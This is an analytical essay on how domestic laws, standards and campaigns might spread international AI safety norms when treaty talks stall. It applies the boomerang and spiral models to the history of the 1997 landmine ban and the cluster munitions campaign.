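# Domestic routes to international AI safety norms when treaty talks stall

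## The boomerang and spiral models, and what a treaty does

International norms on AI safety are shared expectations about how states and companies ought to build, test and use AI, whether or not they are law. Governments often try to write such norms into a treaty, but they have not managed to do so for AI safety. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a person, stalled again in November 2026. These talks run under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any single state can block a decision. On frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, governments have held a series of summits since 2023 that produced declarations but no binding safety treaty.

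A government that wants rules can still make them at home by passing a law, adopting a technical standard, writing conditions into its purchasing contracts or setting up a public body that tests AI models. Such a decision is a domestic entry point if an international norm can start or spread through it. It is unclear how often that happens and how far the resulting norm can substitute for a treaty.

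Political scientists have studied how domestic and international rules influence each other since the 1990s, mostly in campaigns on human rights and weapons. Two of their models, the boomerang and the spiral, are now standard terms. Both were developed to explain how outsiders change the way a government treats its own people. Safety testing for AI is a quite different problem, so whether the models apply to it needs checking before anyone relies on them.

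### The boomerang pattern

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink set out the boomerang pattern in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). It starts when a local group wants its government to change a policy, and the government ignores or represses the group. The group then sends information and appeals to non-governmental organisations (NGOs) abroad. The NGOs lobby their own governments or an international body, and those press the first government from outside. *From Transnational to Transcalar*, an E-International Relations essay by political scientists who have since tried to revise the model, summarises the route as local-international-local.

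One of Keck and Sikkink's main cases is Argentina under the military junta that seized power in March 1976. The security forces abducted people, killed many of them in secret and denied holding them, and the courts gave relatives almost no help. Relatives and local human rights groups took their evidence abroad. Amnesty International sent a mission in November 1976 and published its findings the next year. The United States cut military aid, and in 1978 it held back export credit for an Argentine hydroelectric project until the junta agreed to admit the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The Commission visited in September 1979. Keck and Sikkink link this pressure to the sharp fall in disappearances from 1978 on. A sceptic could reply that disappearances fell because the junta had by then killed most of the people it was after.

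Keck and Sikkink sort the tactics of such networks into four kinds. Information politics means producing credible facts and getting them quickly to people who can use them, as Amnesty did with the testimony it collected. Symbolic politics uses images and events to make a distant abuse easy to grasp. The Mothers of the Plaza de Mayo, for example, became known around the world for walking in front of the presidential palace in white headscarves. In leverage politics, a weak group gets a stronger actor to threaten something the target wants, whether money (the export credit) or its good name. Accountability politics holds a government to its past promises, as when dissidents in Eastern Europe quoted the human rights clauses of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act at the communist governments that had signed it.

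Argentina, once a target of foreign campaigners, later became a source of ideas for other countries, and this part of its history bears more directly on domestic entry points. After the junta fell, the new democratic government published a truth commission report in 1984 and put the former rulers on trial in 1985. Sikkink (2008), in *From Pariah State to Global Protagonist*, credits these steps with helping to start a trend among democratising states of holding individuals, including former heads of state, responsible for human rights violations. Argentines also set up the first human rights forensic anthropology team and held the first "truth trials".

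### The spiral model

In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Sikkink traced how a series of boomerangs affects the target state over the years, and distinguished five phases.

1. Repression. The government silences its opponents, who are too weak or too frightened to resist. The state stays in this phase until a transnational network gathers enough reliable information to put it on the international agenda.
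2. Denial. The government rejects the accusations and usually the norm behind them as well, calling the criticism interference in its internal affairs. Movement out of this phase depends on the strength of the network and on how much the government stands to lose from outside pressure.
3. Tactical concessions. To get some relief, the government frees a few prisoners or lets in an inspector, with no change of heart. The concessions give the domestic opposition room to organise. They also commit the government to a way of talking: once ministers defend themselves in the language of rights, critics can quote them. Some governments crack down again at this point. Others liberalise, or fall.
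4. Prescriptive status. The government, often a new one, ratifies treaties, writes the norm into domestic law and stops disputing that it applies.
5. Rule-consistent behaviour. Officials follow the norm as a matter of routine. Getting here takes continued pressure from home and abroad, because a government can sign a treaty and go on torturing.

Two of the scholars involved later examined that last step more closely. In *Human Rights*, Risse and Börzel (2012) summarised the revised model later published in *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013). Statistical studies had shown that ratifying a human rights treaty does not by itself lead to compliance, and some suggested that violations grew worse afterwards. The revised model therefore separates commitment, when a state accepts a norm as binding, from compliance, when its conduct consistently follows the norm. Four mechanisms can move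 a state from commitment to compliance: coercion, changed incentives, persuasion and the building of administrative capacity. Risse and Börzel concede that pure persuasion is extremely rare in international affairs.

They also listed the conditions under which these mechanisms should work, including regime type. In the 1999 case studies, improvement in an authoritarian state almost always came with a change of regime; Morocco was the exception. Courts and public shaming ought to work better on democracies, while sanctions may backfire there because people take them as an insult. A state also needs the capacity to enforce its own decisions, which the original model had assumed. Compliance is easier where the people who make the promise are the ones who have to keep it. A central government can order its army to stop torturing, but it has much less control over local police forces and even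 less over private firms at the far end of a supply chain.

The remaining conditions concern vulnerability. Material vulnerability is exposure to economic or military pressure. Great powers have little of it, and Risse and Börzel doubt that sanctions alone would move China or Russia. Social vulnerability is a wish to be in good standing with some community. Rich targets can have it too. Shell, for example, lost revenue when campaigners organised consumer boycotts over its conduct in Nigeria. But a target with enough prestige can use it to challenge the norm. Asian governments argued in the 1990s that human rights were a Western value, and the United States weakened the ban on torture for a time after September 2001.

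For AI these conditions are mostly discouraging. The companies that build the most capable models are in the United States and China, two states that outsiders can hardly coerce. A state that agrees to AI rules also relies on private developers to comply with them. Compliance may be easier to enforce than in labour rights, since a regulator has to watch a handful of frontier developers rather than thousands of factories. The companies also have brands and foreign customers, so the Shell route is at least possible.

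### Norm cascades and policy diffusion

The boomerang and spiral models describe change in one target state. Martha Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) describes how a norm spreads across many. It divides the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation, each with its own motives and mechanisms. During emergence, committed individuals and groups persuade a first set of states, which mostly adopt the norm for domestic reasons. The cascade begins at a tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink put at roughly a third of all states. Governments then adopt the norm because others have, even where nobody at home is asking for it. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

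Finnemore and Sikkink's account depends on which states adopt a norm as well as how many, because some states are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Yet the norms against landmines and cluster munitions both cascaded quickly even though the United States, Russia and China opposed the treaties. Scholars had usually said that a norm emerges with the backing of great powers or despite their opposition. Margarita Petrova argues in *World Politics* that a norm can also take off because of that opposition, when NGOs and leading smaller states actively drive the change. If she is right, a fast cascade is weak evidence that the states with the most relevant capability have accepted the norm.

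Rules also spread without a campaign or a moral argument. Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy from one government to another, and it has four mechanisms: learning, imitation, competition and pressure. A government may learn, adopting a rule because it has seen the rule work elsewhere. It may imitate, copying a government it admires without much interest in results. It may compete, adopting or dropping a rule to keep trade and investment from going to a rival. Outside actors may also pressure it with threats, conditions or rewards.

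Charles Shipan and Craig Volden tested for all four mechanisms (learning, competition, imitation and coercion) in a 2008 study of smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities. They found evidence of each, with the effect of imitation fading soonest. American cities share a constitution and a national press, so the result may not apply to countries. Still, it gives a reason to ask why a foreign government copied an AI rule before treating the copy as a lasting gain.

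### Stalled talks and the inverse boomerang

Both advocacy models rest on assumptions that AI campaigners cannot take for granted. The spiral model needs a norm that is already established in international institutions. Argentine activists could appeal to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and to a regional commission with a mandate to investigate, so the dispute was over whether the junta had broken the rules. In her work on civil wars, Susan Burgerman likewise includes the existence of relevant international norms among the necessary conditions for success, according to *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, Price's (2003) review of seven books on the subject. Frontier AI has no agreed rule for a state to deny, concede and finally obey, so campaigners have to establish one first.

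Grafting, Price's term for attaching a new norm to an old one, can partly get around this. Norms against extrajudicial killing emerged quickly because nobody needed to debate the human rights standards they rested on. Opponents of autonomous weapons can graft their case onto the laws of war, which already require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Advocates of AI safety testing can point to the licensing of medicines and aircraft, but this is a weaker precedent because those regimes are mainly domestic and no government has promised others that it will treat AI the same way.

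The boomerang model suits a campaign against something one state is doing at home. Keck and Sikkink found that advocacy networks did best on issues involving bodily harm to vulnerable people, with a short and clear causal chain from the harm to whoever was responsible. A forced disappearance fits that description, but a missing safety evaluation does not, because the harm is in the future and uncertain, the victims can't yet be identified, and the remedy is a procedure that many companies in several countries would have to follow. There is also no single government to press, because the obstacle is often the way an international forum makes decisions.

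*Inverting the Boomerang* (Pallas 2017) describes an "inverse boomerang", in which international NGOs meet a blockage in international policy, launch a transnational campaign and recruit local activists. The campaign then brings renewed pressure back to the international level. A rough version for stalled treaty talks would start with campaigners failing to get a decision in a forum such as the CCW. They would then go to national capitals and find allies among parliamentarians, officials and local groups. Those allies would win a national law or a change of policy, and their government would return to the forum with a different position or help to open negotiations elsewhere.

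This goes a step beyond Pallas's own account, in which local recruits assist the international advocacy directly and need not change any law at home. The extra step matters because a government that has passed a law can bring more to a negotiation than an activist can with a statement. The sequence can also fail at this step, because under a consensus rule a holdout state (one that refuses a rule most others support) can still block agreement after domestic allies have won over a hundred other governments. Either the holdout has to come under pressure itself, or the others have to go ahead without it.

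Pallas also found that inverse boomerang campaigns are substantially less representative of local people, and less accountable to them, than ordinary boomerang campaigns. Audiences still give them the same benefit of the doubt because they presume the campaigns speak for local people, and the campaigns may end up disempowering the people they claim to serve. An AI campaign that sets its demands in London or Washington and then looks for partners in Nairobi would be open to the same objection to its legitimacy.

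### Objections to the models

Price partly agreed with a common complaint that researchers across this literature study successes. Researchers who look only at campaigns that won cannot tell which features mattered, because failed campaigns may have had the same ones. He replied that many of the case studies examined unlikely cases, such as the influence of scientists on Soviet arms control, and that newer work had begun to ask why campaigns succeed in some places and fail in others. The scope conditions of 2013 extend that newer work, but they do not fully answer the complaint, since most of them came from cases the field had already chosen to study.

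Statistical research raises a harder objection. *Justice Lost*, a 2007 article by Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui, inferred from existing research that human rights law matters least among the governments it was chiefly meant for, highly repressive autocracies with no internal advocates of reform. In the models' favor, studies in the same body of work also found that links to international civil society often encouraged reform where law alone had not, and that treaty commitments often improved conduct in democracies and in states with strong civil societies. The evidence therefore supports a narrower model that works where someone inside the country can take up the norm and use it.

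Such people have become harder to reach. Hall, Reiners and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* that 130 countries restrict NGOs' access to foreign funding. They also describe conservative advocates using the same methods, so opponents of a rule can use the boomerang too. One such group, CitizenGo, campaigns online, is modelled on progressive groups and has 18 million members. Advocates have adapted in part by going to the people who write the rules. In human rights, many now spend less effort on diplomats and work informally with the independent experts who interpret UN treaties.

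Other critics dispute the direction of influence. According to the essay in E-International Relations, scholars who applied Keck and Sikkink's theory reduced it to a story of Southern victims and Northern rescuers. The essay acknowledges that this story reflected the dominance of Northern NGOs in the 1990s, and that the original theory was broader. In its contributors' own cases, by contrast, Vietnamese NGOs changed the policies of international HIV/AIDS donors by lobbying from inside, and Mayan beekeepers in Mexico joined local businesses to challenge a multinational company in the Mexican courts. The essay proposes the word "transcalar" for advocacy that moves between municipal, national, regional and global levels in any order and can include governments and firms as partners.

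The transcalar model describes AI policy better than the boomerang model does, since officials and companies often promote rules themselves. But it is less precise, because almost any campaign counts as transcalar. The boomerang model makes a prediction that can fail, which is that a group blocked at home will look abroad and pressure will come back from there.

### Five functions of a treaty

Whether domestic measures can substitute for a treaty is easier to judge if we separate the functions a treaty performs. Five matter here, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, performs all of them, at least on paper.

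| Function | Meaning | In the Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Common definition | All parties use the same words for the same systems and conduct | Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in suitable types and amounts |
| Mutual commitment | Each party accepts limits on the understanding that the others do too | All parties renounce the weapons on the same terms |
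| Coverage of the most capable actors | The states and companies with the most relevant capability are inside the rule | The United States and Russia, which declared the largest stockpiles, both joined in 1997 |
| Checks on compliance | Someone other than the party itself can find out whether it keeps the rule | International inspectors visit declared sites |
| Durability | The rule survives a change of government or of circumstances | The treaty has no end date, and a party must give 90 days' notice to leave |

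The most distinctive function of a treaty is mutual commitment. A government may fear that restraining its own AI developers will give a rival an advantage, and a treaty addresses that fear by binding the rival too. A national law cannot bind another country, although a parliament can make its own limits depend on what other countries do. A treaty is less necessary for checking compliance, since a national regulator that can demand documents and impose fines may know more about a company than any international inspector would.

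Real treaties also fall short of what the table describes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. Many treaties have hardly any enforcement, and Price sets out the long debate over whether these are worth having. Supporters say that a weak treaty establishes a norm that can strengthen over time, as happened with several environmental agreements when governments added stricter protocols to a loose framework. Opponents say that states learn from weak treaties not to take international law seriously. Price leaned towards the supporters but pointed out that nobody had properly counted the weak norms that died out. The fair comparison for a domestic AI rule is therefore the treaty that governments could plausibly have agreed, which might have been a weak one.

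### Evidence that a domestic step caused international change

If one country passes an AI law in March and ten others have similar laws a year later, the first law may have influenced the others. Or all eleven governments may have reacted to the same event, such as the release of a startling new model, or listened to the same companies and advisers, and the first worked faster. The dates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected in 1889 that similar customs in different societies might have a common origin and so could not count as independent cases.

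Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) distinguishes tests by what passing or failing them proves. An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing proves little. For example, if foreign officials drafted their rule before they could have heard of the first one, the first one did not cause it. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing it does little harm. Borrowed wording can come close to a smoking gun, particularly if the copy repeats an odd threshold or a drafting mistake. So can a negotiating record in which delegates cite the foreign law as their reason for changing position.

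Each mechanism of diffusion should leave different evidence. If governments learned from a rule, their officials will have looked at its results, and rules that failed should spread less. Governments that imitate copy the form of a policy whether or not it worked, usually from a country they admire. If competition spread the rule, the governments and firms with the most trade at stake should move first. If governments were pressured, there should be evidence of threats, offers or conditions, and the policy may lapse when these stop. A claim of influence is more convincing if governments that were equally exposed to AI, but not exposed to the original rule, did nothing.

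The evidence needed also depends on which change the domestic step is supposed to have caused. That change might be a vote in a forum, the text of a treaty, a similar law abroad, or a company's conduct in countries with no such law, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. In Argentina, the bargain over export credit is close to conclusive evidence that foreign pressure led the junta to admit the Inter-American Commission. The case that this pressure also reduced disappearances is much weaker, since they had begun to fall before the commission arrived.

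## Landmines: national bans and the treaty of 1997

The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is the best-known case of governments leaving a blocked forum and writing a treaty elsewhere. Several of them had already restricted the weapon at home, so the case is a test of whether domestic steps helped bring about the treaty. An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive hidden on or under the ground that goes off when a person touches it or comes close. The simplest models cost about three dollars and can stay active for decades. In the 1990s mines killed or injured an estimated 26,000 people a year, according to EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Anti-personnel landmines*, a teaching unit on arms control.

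### Export moratoria and the Belgian law of 1995

The United States took the first national step in October 1992, when it suspended its exports of anti-personnel mines. That same month, six NGOs founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). The moratorium left American forces free to use mines, and other governments could copy it without giving up much. In December 1993 the United Nations General Assembly called for a moratorium on exports. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Anti-Personnel Mines around the World* lists Spain, Argentina, Germany, Israel, the Czech Republic and Russia among the countries that announced one. South Africa prohibited exports outright, and Cambodia, one of the world's most heavily mined countries, banned the import and laying of mines.

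Belgium banned transfers in 1993 and then went further. In March 1994 the senators Roger Lallemand and Martine Dardenne, with seven colleagues, introduced a bill titled *Proposition de loi relative aux mines anti-personnel* (Lallemand and Dardenne, 1994). They feared that the CCW's existing protocol on mines would be hard to apply, because nobody could effectively monitor the countries that used mines or force them to comply. Their bill would close the exemptions that let Belgian companies make, sell, import or export mines. It would also bar the army from using, acquiring or supplying mines, except to train deminers, for five years, which the government could renew. The sponsors hoped that this would inspire the CCW's member states, which were due to review the convention in 1995.

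The defence minister wanted to keep the option of using mines in an emergency, but the Senate's defence committee left his reservations out of its favourable opinion. Supporters of the bill told him he did not need an exception, since the army could use even a prohibited weapon in a case of *force majeure*. In the report of the lower house's justice committee, *Wetsontwerp betreffende anti-personenmijnen, valstrikmijnen en soortgelijke mechanismen*, Coveliers (1995) objected that this defence had no clear legal basis and was ethically untenable. Members of the committee still supported the bill. One said that NGOs had been the most determined campaigners against mines, and that Belgium could now urge other countries to follow its example. Another pointed out that Belgium had to complete its own ratification of the CCW within days, or it would attend the review without a vote.

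The Act of 9 March 1995 made Belgium the first country with a comprehensive national ban. Belgium gave up little by passing it. Belgian production had stopped in 1990, and the main manufacturer, whose mines have been found in at least eight countries, went bankrupt in 1993, according to *Belgium Mine Ban Policy* by Landmine Monitor, the ICBL's research arm. A country without a frontier AI developer similarly gives up little when it legislates on frontier AI, and its law restrains few of the companies that develop it.

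The Act also did not explicitly forbid stockpiling, which a later report to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives called an important gap. A second Act, of 24 June 1996, obliged the state to destroy its existing mines. Belgium reported this to the UN Secretary-General in *Letter dated 17 October 1996 from the Permanent Representative of Belgium* (1996). Even parliament had been unsure how many mines there were. In 1995 the minister's representative had put the number at 140,000, while a committee member had put it at 340,000. Belgium eventually destroyed about 433,000.

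In June 1995 the Norwegian parliament passed a binding resolution instructing its government to work for a complete ban on landmines. Switzerland and Canada declared in November that they favoured an immediate international ban. In January 1996 Canada announced a moratorium on the use, production, trade and export of landmines, and France and Switzerland did the same. Several European countries then destroyed their stockpiles.

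### The CCW review and Canada's invitation

NGOs had persuaded France to request the review of the CCW, hoping it would produce a ban. The first session, in Vienna in the autumn of 1995, ended without agreement. The last closed in Geneva on 3 May 1996 with an amended protocol that prohibited undetectable mines and tightened the rules on marking, recording and clearing minefields. Its definition of anti-personnel mines covered only those "primarily designed" to explode on contact with a person, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) feared that a government could escape the rules by claiming another primary purpose for a mine.

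*An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) reports that more than 40 states already supported a total ban by then. Maslen and Herby were both on the ICRC's delegation to the later treaty negotiations. Another 57 states wanted only limits, according to the Canadian Encyclopedia. Under the CCW's consensus practice, a single objection could block a ban, so the larger group did not have to win a vote. The two years of talks still helped the campaign, because NGOs got to know the officials who would later run the breakaway process.

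Canada responded by inviting supporters of a ban to a strategy meeting in Ottawa on 3–5 October 1996. Fifty states attended as full participants and another 24 as observers. In his closing speech, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty, although no draft existed. The request surprised the governments in the room, but the ICRC, the ICBL and the UN Secretary-General backed it at once. Only about 50 governments had publicly supported a comprehensive ban, and most observers thought the amended protocol was the strictest agreement achievable.

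Austria circulated a first draft within weeks. In December 1996 the General Assembly passed resolution 51/45S, which urged states to "pursue vigorously" a binding ban. No state voted against it and ten abstained. Maslen and Herby give 157 votes in favour, while *Adoption of the Convention*, a history on the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website, gives 155. On either figure the vote overstated the real support, because only 97 states endorsed a specific text six months later. At least 58 governments had therefore voted for the principle and then held back.

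### A conference without a veto

The organisers removed the veto in three steps. First, they negotiated outside the CCW, at meetings called by individual governments. Austria hosted 111 governments in Vienna in February 1997 to discuss its draft, and Germany hosted 121 in Bonn in April to discuss verification.

At a conference in Brussels in June 1997, 97 states signed a declaration supporting a complete ban on use, stockpiling, production and transfer, and forwarded the Austrian draft to a final negotiation in Oslo. Maslen and Herby put attendance at the Brussels conference at 156; other accounts give 154. Under Norway's rules for Oslo, only states that formally supported the declaration could take part as voting members. The rest could attend as observers, alongside the ICRC and the ICBL. A government that disliked the ban therefore had to endorse it in principle before it could vote on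 the details.

The last step was a voting rule that let a two-thirds majority decide where consensus proved impossible. If all 97 signatories had come and voted, blocking a text would have taken 33 votes. Norway took the rules from the negotiation of the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions, so the voting rule had a precedent. Maslen and Herby describe the process as a return to the traditional way of making humanitarian law, from which the CCW's consensus practice was a recent departure.

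Some governments thought the Ottawa treaty gave up too much. Australia wanted a disarmament treaty that every state could join, and warned that the Ottawa text might become a "permanent partial solution". The ICRC pointed out that the vast majority of states had observed two earlier weapons bans, even though two of the major powers voted against the 1899 prohibition of dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body, and several states took decades to ratify the 1925 ban on poison gas. It also argued that the treaty would do considerable good even if only a limited number of states applied it.

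That last argument is sound for mines but much weaker for frontier AI. When a government clears its minefields and lays no new ones, people stop dying there, whatever China does. A safety rule that binds a hundred countries without advanced AI developers does little for their citizens if an accident or attack can start in a laboratory in a country that hasn't joined. Governments could copy the Ottawa procedure for an AI treaty, but they would have to show what the treaty would achieve without the United States and China.

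### What the United States asked for

The United States took part in the Oslo negotiations and sought three exceptions. The first would have allowed anti-personnel mines in mixed systems, where they protect anti-tank mines from removal. The second, which concerned Korea, would have exempted activities in support of a United Nations command in places where such a command had concluded an armistice. The third would have exempted mines that a member state had on its territory but did not own, including American stocks in allied countries.

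The other delegations refused all three. They also considered a transition period in which any state could postpone its obligations, but dropped it when the United States found the wording insufficient for it to join early. Under a consensus rule, the American delegation could have traded its agreement for at least some of these changes. In Oslo it could offer only the prospect of its signature, and the majority preferred a ban without the United States to one with a Korean exception.

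The majority compromised with its own members. The time limit for destroying stockpiles grew from one year in the first draft to four, and the limit for clearing mined land grew from five years to ten, with extensions. The definition leaves out anti-vehicle mines fitted with devices that explode when someone tampers with them. This wording goes back to a statement by Germany and more than 20 other delegations at the CCW. Removing the veto thus changed whose objections counted, but states likely to join could still get changes to the text.

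The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997, ahead of schedule. Maslen and Herby credit the chairman, Jakob Selebi of South Africa, and the press attention to mines after Diana, Princess of Wales, died the day before the conference opened. They count 121 governments that signed in Ottawa in December, though later accounts usually say 122. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999.

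### Did the national laws build the coalition?

Many of the governments that steered the process had already restricted mines at home. Belgium hosted the Brussels conference, Canada hosted the first and last meetings, and Norway hosted the negotiations, which a South African chaired. The national restrictions may have built the coalition by settling each government's argument with its own armed forces before the talks began. But the ICBL and the ICRC lobbied these same governments throughout, and may have persuaded them first to restrict mines at home and then to support a treaty. In that case, the restrictions need not have led to the support for a treaty.

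The Belgian record offers some evidence that national laws contributed to the treaty. Parliament overrode the defence minister's reservations, which settled that dispute before Belgian diplomats attended the later meetings. Its members also recorded their international aim in advance, which makes it more believable than a claim of influence made afterwards. However, they wanted to move the CCW review towards a ban, and their prediction failed when the review rejected one.

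The Belgian bill and the treaty define a mine in almost the same words, as a device placed on, under or near a surface and designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. This similarity is weak evidence that the bill influenced the treaty, because both definitions descend from the CCW's mines protocol of 1980, which long predates the bill (an instance of Galton's problem). Maslen and Herby trace the Austrian draft to the CCW review and to disarmament law, especially the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Belgian Act was also weaker than the treaty on the main point. It banned use for five years, with an unwritten excuse for emergencies, whereas treaty members undertake never to use mines under any circumstances. Belgium later amended its law to match the treaty, so by then the treaty was influencing the law.

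Support grew faster after Canada set its deadline, which suggests that the deadline drove the increase. After four years of campaigning and national measures, about 50 states supported a ban in October 1996, up from over 40 in May. The count reached 97 eight months after Axworthy's speech and 121 after fourteen months. Many of the new supporters had not legislated first. At a single meeting of the Organization of African Unity in May 1997, for example, 25 African governments committed to sign. The count passed Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point, a third of all states, between October 1996 and June 1997, though any campaign that reaches 121 signatures has to pass a third at some point.

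Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), an early academic study of the campaign, gives the main credit to transnational civil society. In his account, campaigners put the issue on the agenda, grafted the ban onto older rules such as the protection of civilians, and made governments publicly justify a weapon they had not previously been asked to defend. This shifted the burden of proof to defence ministries, few of which could show that mines were indispensable. Price also stresses emulation, in which governments backed a ban because their peers had done so and they cared about their standing.

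On this evidence, the campaign produced both the laws and the coalition. The national measures made a smaller contribution by giving the first governments the freedom and credibility to host a breakaway process. These governments did not need a comprehensive law to do this, since Canada led the process with only a moratorium and Norway with a parliamentary resolution. The order of events also differs from the inverse boomerang, because campaigners had found their domestic allies before the forum failed. AI campaigners who turn to national capitals only after talks finally break down would be starting later than the ICBL did.

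### National measures and the treaty compared

The national measures supplied some treaty functions before 1997, though thinly.

| Function | National measures, 1992–1997 | Mine Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Common definition | Each government chose its own scope, from exports alone to a full ban | One definition for all, without the word "primarily" |
| Mutual commitment | None; each government acted alone and could stop alone | The same prohibitions for every party, with no reservations |
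| Coverage of the most capable actors | The United States and Russia, for exports only | Neither of them, nor China, India or Pakistan |
| Checks on compliance | National parliaments and courts | Reports to the UN, fact-finding missions and monitoring by NGOs |
| Durability | As long as the law or moratorium lasts; five years, renewable, for the Belgian army | No end date; withdrawal takes six months, or longer for a state at war |

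Within their narrow scope, the national measures achieved better coverage than the treaty. A moratorium required so little that even the United States and Russia announced one, but both rejected the full ban. For AI, this suggests that the most capable states may accept a modest rule, such as a duty to report serious incidents, even if they would refuse it as part of a comprehensive agreement.

Governments at the Bonn talks disagreed about how to check compliance. Some wanted inspections like those in arms control treaties. Others, including Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, argued that a humanitarian treaty did not need inspections and that requiring them might put states off joining. The compromise relies on self-reporting. NGOs took on much of the remaining monitoring through Landmine Monitor, which publishes yearly findings on every country, whether or not it has joined the treaty. Its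 researchers can look for craters, victims and stockpiles, whereas an NGO monitoring the training of AI models would depend much more on what companies chose to disclose.

### How far non-parties complied

Adam Bower argued in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2015) that the treaty influenced the states that refused to join it. On his account, a widely supported treaty changes what other governments expect, so even a powerful non-party damages its reputation by openly using the weapon. Whether the treaty had this effect matters a great deal for any rule that leaves out the most capable actors.

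The American record fits this for most of the period. According to EU Non-Proliferation eLearning, the United States complied in practice with the treaty's bans on use, export and transfer, apart from a single mine used in Afghanistan. The course reports that more than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines. Twelve remained producers in 2023, and only five of those (India, Iran, Myanmar, Pakistan and Russia) were probably actively making them. Legal trade in the mines almost disappeared.

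The trade, however, had largely stopped by the mid-1990s, before there was a treaty. The export moratoria explain that decline better than the treaty does, and it is one of the clearer successes of domestic measures in this case. It is also unclear how much the United States gave up by not using mines in the wars it fought after 1997. Its restraint did not last once mines looked useful again. In 2022 the Biden administration committed the country to joining the treaty eventually, an aim the Trump administration had dropped in 2020. But in November 2024 Biden approved the transfer of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

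A weaker version of Bower's argument still holds. The stigma probably gave states more reason to avoid mines, which is enough to change behaviour when the military benefit is small. Russia and Myanmar still used mines extensively, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). That is about a quarter of the figure for the 1990s, although the older figure was a rough estimate and the newer one counts recorded cases.

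### Withdrawals since 2025

The treaty's members looked more dependable than its non-parties until the summer of 2025, when five of them gave notice that they would leave. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania submitted their withdrawals on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). They cited the threat from Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. At least 22 member states and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern, but all five have since left. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

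Ukraine is a member too, and on 21 July 2025 it announced that it would suspend its obligations until the end of the war. The treaty has no provision for suspension. Under its withdrawal clause, a state that is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the conflict ends. Speakers at a press conference on the 2025 Landmine Monitor, held by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2025), therefore called the suspension unlawful. They called the five withdrawals lawful because those countries were at peace.

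The drafters had argued at length over this clause in 1997. Some states wanted no right of withdrawal, because a government would be most tempted to use it in wartime, when the ban matters most. The compromise addresses that fear, but it also gives a threatened government a reason to leave early, while it still can, as the five did. Anyone who drafts a similar clause for AI should expect governments to leave before a crisis if they believe the rule would bind them during one.

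The five had all joined late. Lithuania ratified in 2003, Estonia and Latvia acceded in 2004 and 2005, and Finland and Poland ratified in 2012, according to *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers 2025), a policy brief from an Estonian think tank. Finnemore and Sikkink's model would predict this pattern, since states that join during or after a cascade often do so because others have, with less conviction at home. But all five also border Russia, counting its Kaliningrad exclave, and that could explain both why they hesitated to join and why they left. Norway borders Russia as well, but its parliament had demanded a ban before there was a treaty, and it has stayed in. Norway is only one case, and its Arctic border with Russia is short, but it offers some evidence that early domestic commitment makes a norm harder to abandon.

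New members have almost matched the number of countries that left. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025 and Lebanon deposited its accession on 1 May 2026, which brings the total to 162, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), an article from the mine clearance charity MAG. But these accessions change less in practice than the departures do. The Marshall Islands has no armed forces, and Tonga's are very small. Lebanon has a much larger army and a great many mines in its soil, but Brigadier General Ziad Rizkallah of the Lebanese Army describes its accession as putting long-standing practice into legal form. Most of the countries that left, by contrast, expected that they would need to break the treaty's restrictions if they stayed.

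## Cluster munitions: national bans, investment bans and the treaty of 2008

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many of them fail to explode when they land and can kill people for years afterwards, as landmines do. In 2008 more than a hundred governments adopted a treaty banning the weapon, again outside the CCW and without the United States, Russia or China.

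The campaign also relied on national laws that forbid banks and pension funds to finance cluster munition manufacturers, a tool that landmine campaigners had used little. These laws can affect a company even if its own government never signs the treaty. Most frontier AI developers would be in that position if the United States and China stayed out of an AI treaty.

### From the Belgian ban to Dublin

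Belgium was again the first country to legislate. In June 2006 it banned the production, stockpiling and trade of cluster munitions, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Belgium Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. The ban had little effect on industry because the country's manufacturer of cluster munitions, which had also made its landmines, was bankrupt, although two other firms had some under development. The effect on the army was greater, since it held 115,210 artillery shells containing about ten million submunitions and the law gave the state three years to destroy its stocks. A contractor finished destroying them in August 2010, more than a year late.

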